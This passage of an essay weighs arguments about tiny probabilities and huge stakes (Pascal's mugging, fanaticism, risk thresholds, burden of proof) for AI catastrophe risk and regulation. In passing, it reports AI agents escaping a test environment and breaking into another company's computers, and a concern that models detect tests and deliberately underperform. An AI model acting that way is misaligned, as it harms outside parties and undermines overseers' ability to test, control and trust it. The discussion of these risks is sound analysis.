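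Explaining why the probability should fall that fast is harder. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason that works for Yudkowsky's story. If one person's choice decides the fate of a trillion others, only about one person in a trillion can be in that position, so any given person is very unlikely to be in it. This reason doesn't apply to Bostrom's version, because the mugger offers the extra days to Pascal alone.

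### Why a 1% risk is different

People sometimes use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to this "bastardized version", and the difference matters a good deal for AI.

One way to recognise a Pascal's mugging is to check whether the argument still works when the stakes are much smaller. If one flight in a hundred crashed, people would refuse to fly for the sake of their own safety alone. Likewise, a 1% or 10% risk of dying because of AI would justify a lot of caution even for someone who cares only about their own family. A critic can say that the 10% is wrong, but that is a dispute about evidence, which calling the argument a mugging doesn't settle.

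The case for acting on a one-in-a-trillion risk depends entirely on how many lives are at stake. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, or $8,000 at $1 million a life. An advocate can justify spending more only by counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, which would raise the expected loss to 10,000 lives. The advocate could reach almost any figure by adding people on other planets. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion risk of this kind from a one-in-a-quadrillion risk either, so the expected loss is one guess multiplied by another.

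Even if the risk of disaster is 10%, one person may have only a tiny chance of preventing it. A five-dollar donation might have a one in many billions chance of changing the outcome, which does look like a mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work to prevent disaster with voting. The average American has had roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting isn't a mugging, because millions of voters together certainly decide the result. The problem is also much smaller for a government, since a law that cut a 10% risk by a tenth would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point.

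Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows that a Pascal's mugging doesn't have to involve magic. His mugger asks Pascal for a pint, using an argument that relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. Whether a story about AI is a mugging therefore depends on how small its probability is, not on how strange it sounds, and a probability of 1% is too high to qualify.

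### Reckless or timid

Suppose someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but fails one time in a thousand. That is clearly a good trade, and so is the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After 100 trades, the ticket still has a 90% chance of working. After 10,000 trades, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. After 50,000, it is below 1 in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night, even though every trade was good.

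Beckstead and Thomas use this story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* to show that every theory of how to value risky prospects has an unpalatable feature. A reckless theory recommends making all the trades, and so giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous. A timid theory permits stopping somewhere, and so passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other choice is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

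Some everyday examples are milder. Francis, in *Summary*, an account of the paper, calls it unreasonably timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

Philosophers call the reckless view fanaticism, and some accept it. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism but keeps transitivity must at some point treat two almost identical probabilities as vastly different. They may also have to let a decision depend on things it can't affect, such as how good people's lives were in ancient India.

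Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism doesn't clearly favour restrictions on AI. A fanatic must also consider the tiny chance that a restriction will prevent AI from bringing an enormous good. The decision then depends on comparing tiny chances of vast outcomes, which nobody can estimate.

### Treating small risks as zero

The main alternative is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk counts as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because he observed that such men don't worry about it. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), set his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that practical decisions never require infinite precision. Just as a carpenter cuts to the nearest millimetre, he argued, people may ignore outcomes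 below some probability, which can vary between decisions.

None of these philosophers gives people much reason to ignore AI. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, which is 12 times Buffon's threshold. Tom's figure of 1 in 3 million is below Buffon's threshold but hundreds of millions of times Monton's. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Petra Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities, she thinks ignoring small probabilities protects people from muggings without defeating the case for protecting the distant future.

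Any threshold makes the estimated value of a precaution jump when the risk crosses it. Under Buffon's rule, a precaution that cuts the risk of extinction from 0.0101% to 0.0099% counts as removing the risk completely, so anyone following the rule would credit it with saving 808,000 expected lives when it saves 16,000. They would give no credit to a second precaution that cuts the risk from 0.0099% to zero, although it would save 792,000 expected lives.

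Thresholds also make a decision depend on how someone describes the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a government ignores any risk below 0.01%. A lobbyist could divide the danger into 200 separate risks of 0.005% each, one for each combination of company, weapon and year. All 200 are below the threshold, so the government would ignore the entire 1%. Extinction from AI is easy to divide into many unlikely scenarios because nobody knows how it would happen.

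Defenders of thresholds can reply by grouping all the ways of reaching the same outcome before applying the threshold, which restores the 1%. The lobbyist might then object that the outcomes aren't quite the same, because in one story everybody dies and in another a single person survives. Defenders can avoid this by asking how likely an outcome *at least* this bad is. Smith's version also lets people lower the threshold when they face many small risks. But someone who lowers it whenever the small risks add up to something serious is already adding them up, so the threshold no longer helps much.

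Aviation regulators deal with the problem by first limiting the total risk, so splitting one failure into ten doesn't increase the risk allowed. American guidance aims for fewer than one catastrophic accident caused by an airliner's systems in 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

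Nobody does the same for AI companies. If 200 training runs each carried an independent 0.005% risk of catastrophe, the company running any one of them could call its own risk negligible, but together they would carry a risk of about 1%. Ignoring rare events is also more reasonable for an individual than for a civilisation. A person who ignores a one-in-a-million risk every day for 80 years has about a 3% chance of ever being harmed by it. A civilisation makes far more choices than that, and it cannot recover if one of them ends in extinction.

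### When possibility is the only argument

People often argue for a precaution without giving any probability. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk, calls this a mere possibility argument. In *Great Uncertainty about Small Things* (2004), a paper on nanotechnology, he proposed asking whether an equally good argument supports the opposite action.

The mugger fails this test. Perhaps he will kill trillions of people if Pascal keeps his wallet, but perhaps some other being will kill them if Pascal gives it away. Without evidence for either story, the two possibilities cancel out. The bare claim that AI might kill everyone fails too, since a pandemic that AI would have stopped might also kill everyone. People who fear AI need a reason to think that it is more likely to cause such a catastrophe than to prevent one. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment is a small piece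 of evidence for that view, and a vaccine designed with AI is a small piece of evidence against it.

Hansson's test also helps assess Ruth's law against companies owning fleets of armed robots. Tom could say that a government that had the only armed robots might massacre people whom a company's robots would have protected. Ruth would then have to explain why a company would be more dangerous than a government, or extend her law to both.

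In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about probability neglect, set out conditions for acting against a risk whose probability is unknown. He rejects the broad precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to prevent harm. He argues that precautions create risks of their own, so anyone who applied the principle consistently could do nothing. He defends a narrower anti-catastrophe principle for cases in which the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign meaningful probabilities. Even then, he says, regulators should consider what a precaution costs, look for a cheaper one, and check that the precaution they choose doesn't create a catastrophic risk itself.

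This weakens one argument for dismissing extinction warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard estimates of the risk because nobody can justify them. Sunstein treats a lack of reliable probabilities as part of the case *for* precaution. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and if they are right, restrictions don't meet Sunstein's conditions. Sunstein's principle also needs something like Hansson's test, because nobody can assign a meaningful probability to the mugger's threat either.

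### Thresholds in use

Astronomers agreed in advance how likely an asteroid impact must be to warrant a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues one when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, with a possible impact in December 2032. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell to about 0.004% within a week.

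Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose the first observations leave a strip of possible positions 100 times as wide as the Earth, so the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. If better observations narrow the strip to 33 times the Earth's width and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations then usually show that the asteroid will miss. Reacting to a 1% risk was sensible because it mostly meant pointing more telescopes at the asteroid, which was inexpensive and likely to settle the question. The forecasters in the 2024 study found no question whose answer would do as much to settle the dispute about AI.

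Nuclear regulators accept only much smaller probabilities. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. A related guideline limits serious damage to a reactor's core to about once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors exactly met that guideline, a core would be seriously damaged somewhere about every 23 years, though most of these accidents need not kill anyone.

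The best-known threshold for an acceptable risk of ending the world comes from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 some of its physicists considered whether a bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, the possibility that YonatanK compares to misaligned AI. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if calculations had put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later said there had never been such a probability, because the reaction was impossible.

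The physicist Max Tegmark revived the idea in May 2025, when he asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of superintelligence. *The Guardian* gave Compton's figure as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's. Tegmark's own estimate of the danger was about 90%. The physicists working on the atomic bomb could calculate how much energy burning nitrogen would release and how much it would lose. AI companies have no comparable theory of how they might lose control, so requiring them to calculate the probability might mainly produce numbers that suit them.

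Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets a numerical probability below which AI companies may ignore a catastrophe. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm but gives no figure for either. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies propose their own criteria for an acceptable risk.

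| Rule | Harm | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warnings | An impact by an object over 10 metres wide | 1% | A warning and more observation |
| US reactor guideline | Serious core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Changes to the plant or its operation |
| Compton, according to Buck | The end of life on Earth | About 3 in a million | Abandoning the bomb |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developers publish how they manage the risk |
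| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Each company's own criteria | Assessment and safeguards |

Compton's standard and the astronomers' imply similar expected losses, though his seems far stricter. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance of an asteroid landing on a city of a million people amounts to 10,000. The responses differ far more, since astronomers only watch the sky, while Compton would have given up a weapon during a world war.

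SB 53 was also written mainly for other scenarios. A company that deliberately used obedient, closely supervised robots to kill people would not have lost control of its model, and might not have used a biological weapon. Murder is already illegal, but SB 53's requirement to plan for catastrophic risks may not oblige a company to plan for misuse by its own owners.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody can show whether a risk is above or below a threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, drug companies must prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. For decades, however, companies there could sell most industrial chemicals unless the government could show that the chemicals posed an unreasonable risk. A new solvent could therefore be sold on evidence too thin for a new medicine to be approved.

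Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people who warn of catastrophe should set out actual pathways to it. Its two writers, longtime critics of predictions of environmental disaster, see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They compare the alarming incidents to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. They also find it odd that RAND's researchers thought AI might secretly take over enough industry to overheat the planet, but not that it might build more nuclear warheads.

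The objection to RAND is good, but it could equally mean that nuclear extinction is more plausible than RAND thought. The comparison with test flights supports the opposite view of the burden of proof, because an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before its planes can carry passengers. Test flights are also supposed to avoid endangering people who aren't involved, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

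Anthropic accepts part of the burden of proof by publishing reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough. It published the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months.

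The argument about misalignment combines several claims. Anthropic, for example, considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment exists anyway, the company thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If these phrases meant 5% and 60%, which are invented figures, the chance of having such a model without adequate safeguards would be 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. The chance of catastrophe would be lower, since the model would also have to be capable of causing one and try to. Most of the reassurance might therefore come from the model not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

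METR's reviewers reached much the same view in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

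The consequences of this review depend on who has the burden of proof. The reviewers think the risk is low, so Anthropic can carry on if critics must show danger. But they don't think Anthropic's evidence rules out misalignment, so it has failed if it must show safety. METR agrees that the risk is low only because the model isn't capable enough, so it will need a new reason to reach the same conclusion about the next model.

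Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR has raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) questioned the reasoning in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automating research was very low. In November, with much better access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which gives little warning if people find out months later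 that a model may have crossed it.

Any company can prove only so much by testing. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about 3 million uses without a failure, in tests that resemble real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and may behave differently or deliberately underperform in them. If they do, even 3 million passed tests would be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

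A government that required proof of safety to Compton's standard would in practice be banning advanced AI. If it instead required critics to prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, it could never stop a project in practice, since the only conclusive proof would come too late. The stronger case for putting more of the burden on developers is that they have the models, the logs and the money to run tests, and they profit from going ahead. Critics can't produce evidence that a company has redacted. It is therefore reasonable to make companies supply the evidence, have independent reviewers judge it, and require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows.

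### What the precaution costs

How strong the evidence has to be also depends on what people are asked to give up. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than

cost ÷ (share of the risk it removes × value of what would be lost).

The table applies this to three precautions with invented costs and effects, valuing each life at $1 million. The fourth column assumes that everyone would die, and the last column assumes that 10 million people would die, as in the killing that Tom and Ruth considered.

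| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed: 8 billion deaths | Probability needed: 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of leading models | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 1% |
| Four-month delays before release | $100 billion | 2% | 1 in 1,600 | 50% |
| Ten-year ban on stronger AI | $50 trillion | 50% | 1.25% | Never worth it |

On these figures, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the testing and the delays. They would disagree only about the ban. A critic who refutes the 20% estimate has given a reason to oppose the ban, but not outside testing.

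Real sacrifices are harder to establish. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that the company's strict filters against bioweapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors advertise their looser ones. He also says that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, and so probably lost much of a lead of several months. Amodei has an interest in making these sacrifices look large. thezvi accepts that they were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

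Precautions can lead to deaths as well as expense. If stronger AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, a ten-year ban would mean 10 million more deaths, which raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the ban from 1.25% to 1.5%. A ban might also increase the risk of extinction by allowing a more reckless country to get ahead. In that case, no probability of catastrophe would justify it, and a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case against it.

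Ruth's law would be much cheaper than a ban on AI. Suppose companies had to spend $1 billion on human guards, and this removed a tenth of the risk that AI's owners kill 10 million people. The law would be worth its cost if the probability of the killing were above 0.1%. Its benefit would be worth $15 billion on Ruth's estimate of 1.5%, but only $300,000 on Tom's.
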